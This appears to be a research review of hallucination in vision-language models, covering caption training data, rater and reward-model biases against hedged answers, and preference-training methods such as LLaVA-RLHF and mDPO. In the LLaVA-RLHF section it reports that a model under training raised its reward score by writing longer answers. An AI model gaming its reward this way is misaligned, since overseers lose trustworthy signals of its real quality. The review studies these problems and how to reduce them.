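Zhai and colleagues trained LLaVA on instruction sets of different sizes. With 80,000 examples, the model put an invented object in 72% of its captions. With 158,000 examples it did so in 82%, and with a separate set of 2.4 million, in 87%.

The last figure is hard to interpret because the model trained on the largest set wrote much longer captions, averaging 297 words against 92 and 110 for the other two. It also named 18 objects per caption instead of nine, which gave it twice as many chances to get one wrong. Of the objects it named, 23.3% were invented, slightly fewer than the 25.3% for the model trained on 158,000 examples. The two smaller sets are easier to compare fairly, since both models named about nine objects per caption. Between them, the share of invented objects rose from 19.7% with the smallest set to 25.3% with the 158,000 examples.

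GPT-4 wrote the training captions from an existing list of the objects in each photograph, with instructions to stick to that list. It did not make objects up, although Zhai and colleagues had suspected that it did. However, some of the listed objects were so small, blurry or hidden that human observers struggled to find them.

Their explanation distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Contextual knowledge links a word to something in the image features. Parametric knowledge links a word to other words and is stored in the model's parameters. Suppose the training captions keep mentioning a computer mouse next to a laptop, but the mouse is too small to show up in the features. The model can still lower its loss by learning that laptops come with mice, a shortcut that the theory of ignored images allows. It will then describe a mouse on desks that don't have one.

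In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) illustrate how what a model sees competes with what the text leads it to expect. As they shrank a car in a test picture, the model's score for the word "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's size. When they changed the opening words from "In this picture," to "On the road," for the picture with the smallest car, the score rose sharply. The new opening also raised the score when the image was blank. The test used a single scene and involved no training.

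Two experiments from 2026 repeated the test with richer captions. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 2,500 and 10,000 image descriptions from Qwen3-VL-8B, a much newer model with better vision. LLaVA's POPE score fell below its starting value of 85.87, and fell further with more data. Its captions also got worse on a second benchmark, AMBER.

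In Chen and colleagues' example, the teacher describes a room with a mouse near a laptop, a green glass object in a corner and a floor lamp in the background. The student describes a mirror above the fireplace, a poster and a blue wall, none of which exist. It has learned to describe as much as the teacher does without learning to see as much. Chen and colleagues did not train on equally long captions limited to what LLaVA could see, so some of the damage may come from training on little besides long descriptions.

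In *ReflectCAP*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) used newer models to compare two sets of captions for the same images from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people. One set consisted of the 9,647 human-written captions. A model wrote the other set with the help of short notes on its habitual mistakes and omissions.

| Model | Training captions | Claims that are true | Questions the caption answers |
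|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | None | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| | Human-written | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| | Model-written, with notes | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| | Human-written | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| | Model-written, with notes | 69.9% | 63.5% |

Training on the human captions made both models less accurate and added almost no useful detail to their descriptions. Training on the model-written captions improved both accuracy and detail, so a model can learn to describe more without guessing more. Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the model-written captions staying within what the model can see. That is plausible, but the two sets of captions also differ in style, and the experiment can't separate the effects.

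Another of their results suggests that accuracy can drop without any training. When they put three human-written example captions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's prompt, the share of true claims fell from 68.3% to 49.9%, a bigger drop than fine-tuning caused. For the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, it fell only from 83.6% to 81.9%, and the captions answered more questions than before. The small model may have copied details from the examples. But the result also fits the possibility that the model matches the level of detail the user seems to expect and fills in what it cannot see, which is a simpler explanation than wrong associations between words. If so, a preference for specific answers could have the same effect even if no individual caption is at fault.

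### How detailed captions teach a model to keep going

A model ends its answer by producing a special end-of-sequence token, which competes with ordinary words for probability at every step. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that overly detailed captions do much of their harm by making the model less likely to produce this token. Suppose a model has described the desk, the laptop and the lamp, can make out nothing else, and gives a fairly high probability to stopping. If the training caption goes on to mention a mouse, training raises the probability of the caption's next word and so lowers the probability of stopping. After enough captions like this, the model keeps writing after it has described everything it can see.

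The argument holds only if the model's tendency to end a caption depends on what it sees, so Yue and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B on a sample of 500 detailed captions. Adding noise to the image made the model more likely to stop. Joining a second, random image to the first made it less likely to stop, and so did hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption. The model seems to compare what it has written with what it can see, and to stop when little remains to describe. So it already has a crude way to avoid guessing, which ordinary training on detailed captions suppresses.

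Their remedy is a small change to the loss. Wherever the training caption continues, they leave the end token out of the probability calculation, so training no longer lowers the token's probability there. Where the caption ends, they train as usual. After one pass through LLaVA's instruction data with this change, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. The captions became about a quarter shorter, but the share of real objects they mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 74.3%.

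The same extra training with the ordinary loss left hallucination roughly unchanged. Cutting captions short, or penalising length when the model writes, gave a worse tradeoff between avoiding invented objects and mentioning real ones. The method therefore removes more of the model's guesses than shortening captions alone does.

Yue and colleagues also tested the data itself. They scored every training example by how strongly it would discourage stopping, then trained the older LLaVA-7B from scratch with different fifths of the data removed:

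| Examples removed | Captions with an invented object | Share of real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| The most discouraging fifth | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| A random fifth | 35.5% | 61.9% |
| The least discouraging fifth | 46.6% | 68.6% |

In the last case, the model's captions became nearly twice as long, although the average length of the training examples hardly changed, so the model was not just copying the length of its training data. However, the runs are noisy. Removing the most discouraging tenth made no difference, and removing three tenths helped less than removing two tenths.

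The score measures how a caption affects stopping, and Yue and colleagues did not check whether the captions with bad scores described details the model could not see. Stopping is also an option only in open-ended description. A user who asks for the number on a distant plate needs either the number or a statement that the plate is unreadable, and a model that has learned when to end a caption may still not have learned when to say that it can't read something.

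### Rewriting captions to fit the model

*Bridging the Visual Gap* (Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowAda, a method that tries to identify the details a given model can't handle and edit them out of its training captions. One example is a DOCCI photograph of a monorail in Las Vegas, whose caption mentions three limousines parked under the track and a hotel with "SAHARA" written down its side.

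A language model first turns the caption into questions, such as what kind of vehicle is visible and how many limousines are under the track. The vision-language model answers each question several times from the image alone, and a language model marks the answers against the caption. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{right answers} + \text{wrong answers}}.$$

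In the example, the model correctly says "monorail" six times out of ten, which gives a difficulty of 0.4. It gets the number of limousines right four times out of ten, for a difficulty of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the monorail counts as known and the number of limousines as unknown. Google's Gemini model then rewrites the caption without the unknown details, which leaves it still true but much less specific. "Three limousines" becomes "vehicles", the Sahara becomes "a hotel", and the lettering becomes "text".

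The main experiments used a stricter threshold of 0.2, which kept a detail only if the model got it right at least 80% of the time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this shortened the human-written captions from 122 words to about 81. The captions have to be rewritten for each model, because only about half of the unknown questions were the same for all three models tested.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B after training | Original captions | Rewritten captions |
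|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claims, automatic scoring | 47.2% | 33.7% |
| Contradicted claims, human scoring | 33.4% | 17.1% |
| True details recalled, automatic scoring | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| True details recalled, human scoring | 48.1% | 31.8% |
| Words per caption | 109 | 55 |

In human scoring, the rewritten captions halved the rate of contradicted claims but also made the model leave out a third of the true details it would otherwise have mentioned. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use. Someone who relies on captions because they can't see the picture may want more detail, or may care more that none of it is false. The human scores come from only 20 images per model, with three annotators judging each claim, while the automatic scores come from a much larger test set.

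It is less clear that KnowAda works by matching captions to the model's vision. Yanuka and colleagues ran a control that used the same rewriting process but removed random details instead of unknown ones. Under automatic scoring, the control had a contradiction rate of 34.7%, compared with 33.7% for KnowAda, and recalled 23.9% of true details, compared with 25.8%. Random removal therefore achieved 12.5 of the 13.5 points of improvement in the contradiction rate, so most of the benefit came from asking for less detail of any kind, though Yanuka and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that unknown details are the problem. The results for PaliGemma, another small model, are consistent with this benefit coming from less detail. Its captions did not get shorter after training on rewritten human captions (65 words, up from 62), and its contradiction rate fell only from 41.6% to 38.3%.

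A wrong answer in the probing step also doesn't prove that the model can't see the detail. The image features may contain it even if the language model doesn't use it, as often happens with colours and shapes. KnowAda deletes such details too, although better training might have taught the model to use them.

Zhai and colleagues provide better evidence that visibility matters separately from length. They used an object detector to identify which objects in each training photograph it could find and which it missed. They then trained a small add-on to LLaVA-7B with two kinds of captions, one limited to the objects the detector had found and one that also included the rest. A setting switched the model between the two modes. In the restricted mode, 20.9% of the objects the model mentioned were invented, compared with 26.6% in the other mode, even though its captions were longer (134 words instead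 of 109) and covered slightly more of the real objects. GPT-4 had written the restricted training captions from scratch, so writing style may again explain part of the gap.

### From captions to comparisons

None of these experiments trained a model on comparisons between answers. Chen and colleagues argue that preferred answers from stronger models do the same harm, but they tested this only with supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimization also uses a rejected answer, which can change the outcome.

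In the limousine example, if the preferred caption counts three limousines and the rejected one says "vehicles", DPO pushes the model towards a number it can't see and away from the safe wording, which may well be worse than supervised training. If both captions count three limousines and differ only in how they describe the sky, the effects on the number largely cancel out. If the rejected caption has the wrong number and the preferred one says "vehicles", the pair trains the model to be cautious. Preference pairs can also make the end token less likely when the longer answer wins, or more likely when the shorter one does. A supervised experiment has no rejected answers, so it can't show which of these effects dominates in a real dataset.

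The captions also never said that something was too small to make out. They left a detail out, replaced it with a vaguer word or stated it as fact. Another experiment by Zhai and colleagues came closest to marking uncertainty. They put brackets around the objects that the detector had missed and trained LLaVA-7B on the result. On new photographs, the model bracketed one or two objects per caption. Of those, 63.9% were invented, compared with 17.1% of the objects it left unbracketed. So even a small model from 2023 could learn to mark many of its own guesses when the training data marked details that were hard to see. In preference training, raters would have to supply the marks that the detector supplied automatically here.

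## What raters and reward models prefer: specific, plain and hedged answers

Zhai and colleagues used an object detector to mark what was hard to see. In preference training, the people or AI models that compare answers have to do this, so the outcome depends on what they prefer. Suppose one answer gives the distant car's number plate as "ABC 1234" and the other says "possibly ABC 1234, though it is blurry". A rater might choose the first because it is correct and easier to use, because a complete number sounds as if somebody has read it, or because doubt sounds weak. The label is the same for all three reasons, but the reason matters when the number is wrong. A rater who wants correct detail will mark the wrong number down if they can check it. A rater who likes precise-sounding answers will keep rewarding guesses, and one who dislikes doubt will penalise the model for admitting that it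 guessed.

### True detail

People prefer informative descriptions to padded ones. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) took 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection with five human-written captions per picture. They had GPT-4o-mini merge the five captions into one dense description and pad a single caption into a wordy one that added no information. For a photograph of three girls playing a video game, the dense version mentions a Nintendo Wii with wheels, while the wordy one stretches a nine-word caption to 23 words. Thirty people then chose between dense and wordy descriptions matched for length, and clearly favoured the dense ones. Word frequency and readability did not explain their choices.

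The extra detail came from people who had looked at the photograph, so this experiment can't show whether raters also like false detail. Kapur and colleagues tested false detail with an automatic score instead of people. They checked 37 dense descriptions for errors, then had GPT-4o-mini change one detail in each. To rank the right photograph among all 5,000, they used CLIPScore, which rates how well a text matches an image. The change worsened the photograph's average rank from 17 to 31. The wordy captions in the full collection averaged 34, so by this measure one false detail worsens the match about as much as leaving out most of the detail.

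CLIPScore is a doubtful substitute for a human rater, though. In *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025), it matched human choices on longer captions only 32.5% of the time and tended to rank models in the opposite order from people. The study used 6,522 human comparisons of detailed captions, written by 14 models and by people, for high-resolution photographs from DOCCI. The raters were graduate students in language processing, including four of the authors, and spent an average of 142 seconds on each comparison. They first tried scoring each caption from 1 to 5 but disagreed too much, because most captions covered the main content of the picture.

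Raters were asked to weigh accuracy against detail. Under their guidelines, calling an otter "a small animal" is accurate but less informative than "an otter", and a caption that mentions something clearly absent should lose heavily. In one published example, a caption lost because it speculated, without basis, that the cars outside a showroom meant a large inventory. In another, a caption that called the figure in a mural "possibly a deity or spiritual figure" beat one that called it a woman, so a hedged specific description can beat a plain vague one. But these examples are hand-picked, and raters voted on whole captions, so the results don't isolate how raters compare a false specific claim with a true vague one. None of the eight guidelines covers captions that describe a detail as unreadable.

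Even these careful raters often disagreed. Two of them gave the same verdict on 78% of 400 shared pairs, or 68% when ties are included. GPT-4o, the best automatic judge, matched people 63% of the time. Always choosing the longer caption matched them 59% of the time, although the guidelines warn against rewarding length.

Cheng and colleagues think GPT-4o fell short on closely matched captions partly because it missed fine details in the images. A judge that misses such details would also miss wrong guesses about them during training. However, GPT-4o trailed the human raters by about as much on the easiest pairs (74% against 81%) as on the hardest (56% against 62%), and giving it a human-written caption for reference didn't improve its agreement on individual pairs. Missed details are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

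### Detail that only sounds precise

People sometimes choose a precise answer even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) attribute this to a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one study, they told people that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, "140–150" or "50–300". Ninety percent chose "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the correct answer.

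Their model adds a penalty for error to a penalty for vagueness. If $t$ is the true answer, $m$ the middle of the estimate and $g$ its width, one can write the total penalty as

$$\frac{|t-m|}{g} + \alpha\,h(g),$$

where $h$ grows with the width and $\alpha$ is the weight on informativeness. The error term is 1.4 for the narrow estimate and 0.06 for the wide one. If $h$ is the natural logarithm, the narrow estimate wins whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.42.

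The result may not apply to number plates, because the "wrong" estimate in this example was slightly closer to the truth. The narrow estimate is centred on 145, which is off by 14, and the wide one on 175, which is off by 16. A near miss is useful for a count, a height or somebody's age, but a plate number with one wrong character identifies a different car, so raters who know the correct number have little reason to excuse the error.

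Many raters won't know whether a specific answer is accurate. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) points out that listeners can judge at once how informative an estimate is, but often learn only later how accurate it was. A rater who labels a pair of answers and moves on never learns how accurate they were.

Research on eyewitnesses suggests how people judge details they cannot check. In Bell and Loftus (1988), *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, mock jurors read conflicting accounts of a car accident, and the relative amount of detail affected how credible the witnesses seemed. A 1989 follow-up, described in Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, is closer to the choice between guessing and abstaining. A defence witness gave either many or few trivial details. When nobody asked the prosecution's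 witness about the items in a store, the amount of defence detail made no significant difference to the verdict. When she said she couldn't remember them, 47% of jurors voted guilty if the defence witness had given few details, but only 6% if that witness had given many.

Trivial detail therefore had the most influence when compared with an admission of ignorance. A preference pair creates the same contrast when one answer gives a plate number and the other says "I can't read it", and a rater who sees only a thumbnail can't check the number either. Image raters don't have to decide which of two people has the better memory, so the effect could be much weaker for them.

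A direct test would pair a wrong plate number with a true but vague description, such as "a white plate with dark characters", and vary whether raters could zoom in and how much time they had. A second version would replace the description with an abstention. If the courtroom result carries over, raters should prefer the wrong number to the abstention most often when they can't zoom in. Zooming in may not be enough for details such as the number of people in a distant crowd, because raters might still choose a precise answer that is slightly wrong.

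People also favour informativeness when they write answers. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precisely to answer questions, and those who knew little often gave more precise answers than their confidence justified. A "don't know" option let them avoid this. In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 experiments, people were asked for ranges they were 95% sure contained the answer, but only 43% of the ranges did. An essay co-written by Mandelkern argues that such narrow guesses need not come from overconfidence, since people also want to be informative. Either way, people who write example answers for training may guess at blurry details unless their instructions let them abstain.

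The ranges in the 1997 experiments were too narrow, but wider ranges still went with larger errors (average correlations were between 0.71 and 0.82 across three ways of asking). Listeners can therefore reasonably treat precision as a sign of knowledge. The same habit leads them to credit a model with knowledge when it gives all seven characters, even if it cannot read them.

### Expressed uncertainty

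Raters seem to prefer plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four collections of text comparisons for hedges, such as "I think", and emphatic phrases, such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In pairwise comparisons, raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. A model usually presents a guessed plate number as a plain statement, which is the style these raters favored.

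These preferences are slight, but training can enlarge them. If "9% more often" means odds of 1.09 to 1, DPO's exact solution at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of plain wording over hedged wording by about 2.4.

Raters may have rejected hedged answers because they were worse in other ways, so the counts don't prove that raters objected to the hedges. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their confidence on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who rejects hedged answers will also reject more wrong answers, even without knowing the subject.

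Hedges help people decide whether to act on an answer. In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 players only the opening words of each answer from an AI. The players relied on nearly 90% of the answers with plain or emphatic openings and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones, so they treated plain wording as confident. In another version, where hedges appeared only on wrong answers and players learned the result of each round, players made the correct decision 97% of the time on average.

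Emphatic wrong answers did more lasting harm than hedged right ones. Players who saw five emphatic wrong answers early in the game averaged 86% in later rounds where the wording was reliable again, while players who saw five hedged right answers averaged 98%. Raters who compare isolated pairs of answers never experience these later effects.

People's reactions to a hedge also depend on its form. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people who received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisors who were "not sure", but they did not rate advisors lower for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for calling one event more likely than another. People did dislike "probably" from advisors who otherwise seemed confident, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.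 In all but one of the relevant studies in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people tended to follow numerical forecasts more when they included a confidence interval.

When a license plate is blurred, raters may prefer "the last digit is a 3 or an 8" to "I'm not sure, but I think it's a 3". The first answer is also more useful to someone trying to find the car.

### How reward models treat hedges

Zhou and colleagues also tested an OpenAssistant reward model trained on the same four collections. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged would give plain wording a 99.7% chance of being preferred, a much stronger preference than the slight one in the data. The test probably exaggerated the gap,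 because the openings had no answer attached.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same reward model and four newer ones with complete answers. On questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, it compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Only the hedge differs, so answer quality can't explain a preference between the two. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer lowest.

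All five models generally scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they were hedged. The models also picked the right answer over a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often, on average, when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | How often a hedged wrong answer beats a plain wrong one, across four datasets | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged | Accuracy lost after correction |
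|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 27–39% | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The one exception is AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a collection of questions with believable wrong answers, where hedged wrong answers won 62.6% of the time. DeBERTa, the older model that Zhou and colleagues tested, had the smallest penalty, but it had less accuracy to lose because it did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones in mathematics.

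Reward models also respond poorly to explicit confidence ratings. Leng and colleagues (2025) attached ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how the scores changed, and Fein and colleagues later ran a similar test with "low", "medium" and "high". A calibrated reward model would favour "high" on right answers and "low" on wrong ones. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the rating that scored best and whether the reward model had identified the right answer. It was only 0.35 for the best of the five models and practically zero for DeBERTa.

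Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias against hedges without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of internal numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, before it computes the score. They averaged these lists over hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain answers, and scaled the difference to get a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each list that lies along that direction:

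$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the hedging component completely. The accuracy lost to hedging fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, where a negative number means hedging helped slightly. Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected models favoured hedges selectively. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the corrected Skywork-Llama-8B chose plain wording 65% of the time on questions it had judged correctly, but only 34% of the time on questions it had got wrong. Its internal features had therefore contained some information about its own reliability, which its general bias against hedges had masked.

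The same method was less reliable for confidence ratings. At full strength, it raised Skywork-Qwen-8B's correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 but reduced Skywork-Llama-8B's from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues tested their correction for hedges only on reward models, so we don't yet know whether a model trained against the corrected scores would hedge in the right places.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a length penalty shortened the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as intended, but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty. A developer who penalises long captions to reduce invented objects could therefore get shorter captions whose remaining guesses sound more certain.

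A reward model can favour vague answers over specific ones and still penalise answers that admit doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives an example of the preference for vague answers, in which most people chose a response with a few technical details but preference models chose one with many broad and shallow claims.

Image captions can contain unsupported detail and vague filler. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split captions from six models into quarters and compared them with human-written references. On average, the share of content that contradicted the reference was 10 percentage points higher in the middle than in the first quarter. Generic content, which matched nothing in the reference, rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last.

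The proposed reward adds points for supported claims, subtracts points for contradictions and leaves omissions neutral. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model is confident enough, as the theory describes. But the reward also penalises generic sentences near the end of a caption. "The plate is too small to read" matches nothing in a reference that lists the plate number, so the reward might treat it as filler.

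### Hedges that fall on errors

A hedge is more useful when it marks an answer that is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this with a picture puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person who knows the target pattern describes which piece to place, and an AI chooses from 24 pieces that are easy to confuse. In the main study, 210 participants took the person's role in recorded games and decided whether to accept each of the AI's moves, only 36% of which were right.

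| What participants received | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

With the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description made errors easier to catch because participants could compare it with the piece they had asked for. Detail had the opposite effect in the mock trials, where jurors had nothing to compare it with.

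Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to 36 wrong moves and no right ones, using their knowledge of the right answers. Acceptance of those wrong moves fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of right moves went from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant.

In real use, the wrong moves aren't known in advance. When hedges were placed according to the AI's stated uncertainty, 29 of 42 (69%) fell on wrong moves, barely more than the 64% expected from random placement. Compared with precise descriptions alone, these hedges made the AI sound much less confident but didn't significantly change which moves people accepted. There were signs of harm, however, as people accepted the 13 right moves that carried a hedge 49% of the time, against 87% without one.

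When Poelitz and colleagues put more pieces that looked alike on the board, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's stated uncertainty barely changed. The AI often became confident in a wrong piece that resembled the right one, instead of spreading its confidence across the similar pieces. A model could be just as confident when it mistakes a blurred 8 for a 3.

The study measured whether people accepted a move, not which of two messages they would reward, but it suggests that disliking hedges is partly reasonable. Hedges that appear almost at random make right answers less useful without reliably marking wrong ones. But if raters penalise all hedges for this reason, training will make hedges rarer instead of teaching the model where to put them.

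### From text to images

Zhou and colleagues analysed text-only comparisons, and Fein and colleagues tested reward models on text alone. The length-penalty experiment and the example of vague answers from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also used only text. Kapur and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues used photographs, but studied detail and accuracy, not how raters respond to doubt. The puzzle study combined pictures with hedges, but its pieces were easy to confuse with one another, not too small or blurred to see.

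The reward-model results would apply here only if reward models that take images are also biased against hedges. That seems likely, since they are often built on language models and a hedge is a matter of wording. It would be easy to test by showing such a model photographs of a readable plate and an unreadable one, and comparing its scores for the same number with and without a hedge.

For the human results from text to carry over to images, raters would have to rely on tone as much as they do with text they can't verify. A rater who can read the plate can reject a wrong number however confident it sounds, so the hedge should matter mainly when both answers give the same number. A rater who sees only a thumbnail has little besides tone to judge by, so the text results should apply more directly.

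Nearly all of this evidence concerns hedges that still give an answer. An abstention gives no answer, so raters may like it even less than a hedge. But unlike "I'm not sure", which describes the speaker, "the plate is too small to read" describes the picture, so raters can check it if they see the same copy as the model.

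## Preference optimization against visual hallucination

Since 2023, many groups have used preference training to make vision-language models hallucinate less, and hallucination rates have dropped a lot. But most of their benchmarks count invented objects, and a model can invent fewer objects by using the image better, by saying less or by admitting what it can't see. To tell these apart, we need to know who could see the details in the training comparisons, what the preferred answers said about them, and whether any answer was an abstention, since raters can reward "the plate is too small to read" only if that answer appears in a comparison.

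### LLaVA-RLHF

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built what they describe as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about images, at a cost of about $3,000. The model wrote both answers in each pair, so the comparisons included its typical mistakes. Raters were told to put honesty first by choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer had more. The instructions also said that a good answer should express its uncertainty.

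These instructions are close to those that follow from the theory. Many of the images came from COCO, whose photographs are usually 640 pixels on the longer side, while the 7-billion-parameter model received images at only 256 by 256 pixels. Raters could therefore see some details that the model couldn't and had reason to mark down wrong guesses about them. But they could prefer an abstention only if the model happened to write one.

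The model also received the raters' judgments only through a reward model, which started from the same supervised model and perceived images just as poorly. Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, and that the model being trained raised its score by writing longer answers. They tried a larger reward model with higher-resolution input (336 by 336 pixels). They also gave the reward model extra text about each image, usually five human-written captions, and added penalties for long answers and for wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions.

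| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6, higher means less hallucination) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, small reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, large reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| The same, with added text and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

The larger reward model made answers more appealing without making them more truthful. The added text and penalties helped a little, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Sun and colleagues also warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. Captions can't help much with fine details either. A caption for a street photograph might mention parked cars, but it won't give a plate number, so an invented number wouldn't contradict the caption.

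Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, later tested the finished LLaVA-RLHF model on AMBER, a benchmark of about 1,000 photographs with lists of the objects in them. It hallucinated in 46.6% of its answers and mentioned 53.2% of the listed objects. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B were 34.7% and 51.6%. LLaVA-RLHF was clearly not cautious, but the two models have different starting points, so this comparison doesn't show that the feedback increased hallucination.

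Sun and colleagues present two of LLaVA-RLHF's answers as improvements, although one is more specific than the evidence allows and the other is a refusal. The first question asks where a photograph was taken. According to the reference answer, a sign reading "Welcome to Houston, Texas" shows that it is an airport in Houston. The original LLaVA answered only that it was an airport. LLaVA-RLHF placed it in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that the sign gave the airport's name. That location may be right, but the reference answer doesn't support it, because Houston has two major passenger airports and the sign doesn't distinguish between them.

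The second question asks for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, but the motorcycle is parked and has no rider. Two earlier versions of the model answered "a woman" and "a man". LLaVA-RLHF replied that the image didn't provide enough information, discussed what gender the rider might be, and warned against judging gender by appearance. That is better than inventing a rider, but the image shows the right answer, which is that nobody is on the motorcycle. The warning would also apply to a clear photograph of a rider, so the model may have learned caution about gender instead of missing evidence.

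### DPO without the pictures

Most later work replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, whose loss can fall without the model using the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They trained Bunny, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons between answers from a pool of 12 models, using preferences from GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that takes images. They then repeated the training with all the images removed.

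The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench as the version trained with them, or slightly better. Ordinary DPO had therefore taught Bunny little beyond what it could learn from the text of the answers, such as which kinds of answer GPT-4V tends to prefer. The test is weak because DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28 on 96 questions, which left little room for a difference to show.

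Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, studied the same problem by measuring how much more likely a model was to give an accurate answer than a hallucinated one, with and without the image. Before preference training, this difference had much the same distribution in both cases, so the language prior largely determined which answer was more likely, even when the image was available.

### Conditioning DPO on the image

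Wang and colleagues' remedy is to compare images as well as answers. They keep the ordinary DPO loss and make a worse copy $m_l$ of each training image $m_w$. They then take the preferred answer $y_w$ to the question $q$ and measure how much training has changed its probability with each image. A second loss term rewards the model for raising that probability more with the good image than with the worse one:

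$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\right).$$

Both sides have the same question and answer, so a change that depends only on the text cancels out and leaves this term at its starting value of 0.69. The model can reduce the term only by responding to the difference between the images.

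A third term, the anchor, penalises the model when the preferred answer's probability drops below its starting value, as can happen under ordinary DPO.

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, use the same image comparison with noisy copies and add terms that give more weight to the words that differ between the preferred and rejected answers. Their 5,000 training examples came from people who had corrected hallucinations in model-written answers. Xie and colleagues instead edit photographs with an image generator, so that an answer true of one version is false of the other. They also change the training target to

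$$\hat\pi(y\mid v,x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid v,x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $v$ is the image and $x$ the question. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher value favours answers that the image makes more likely.

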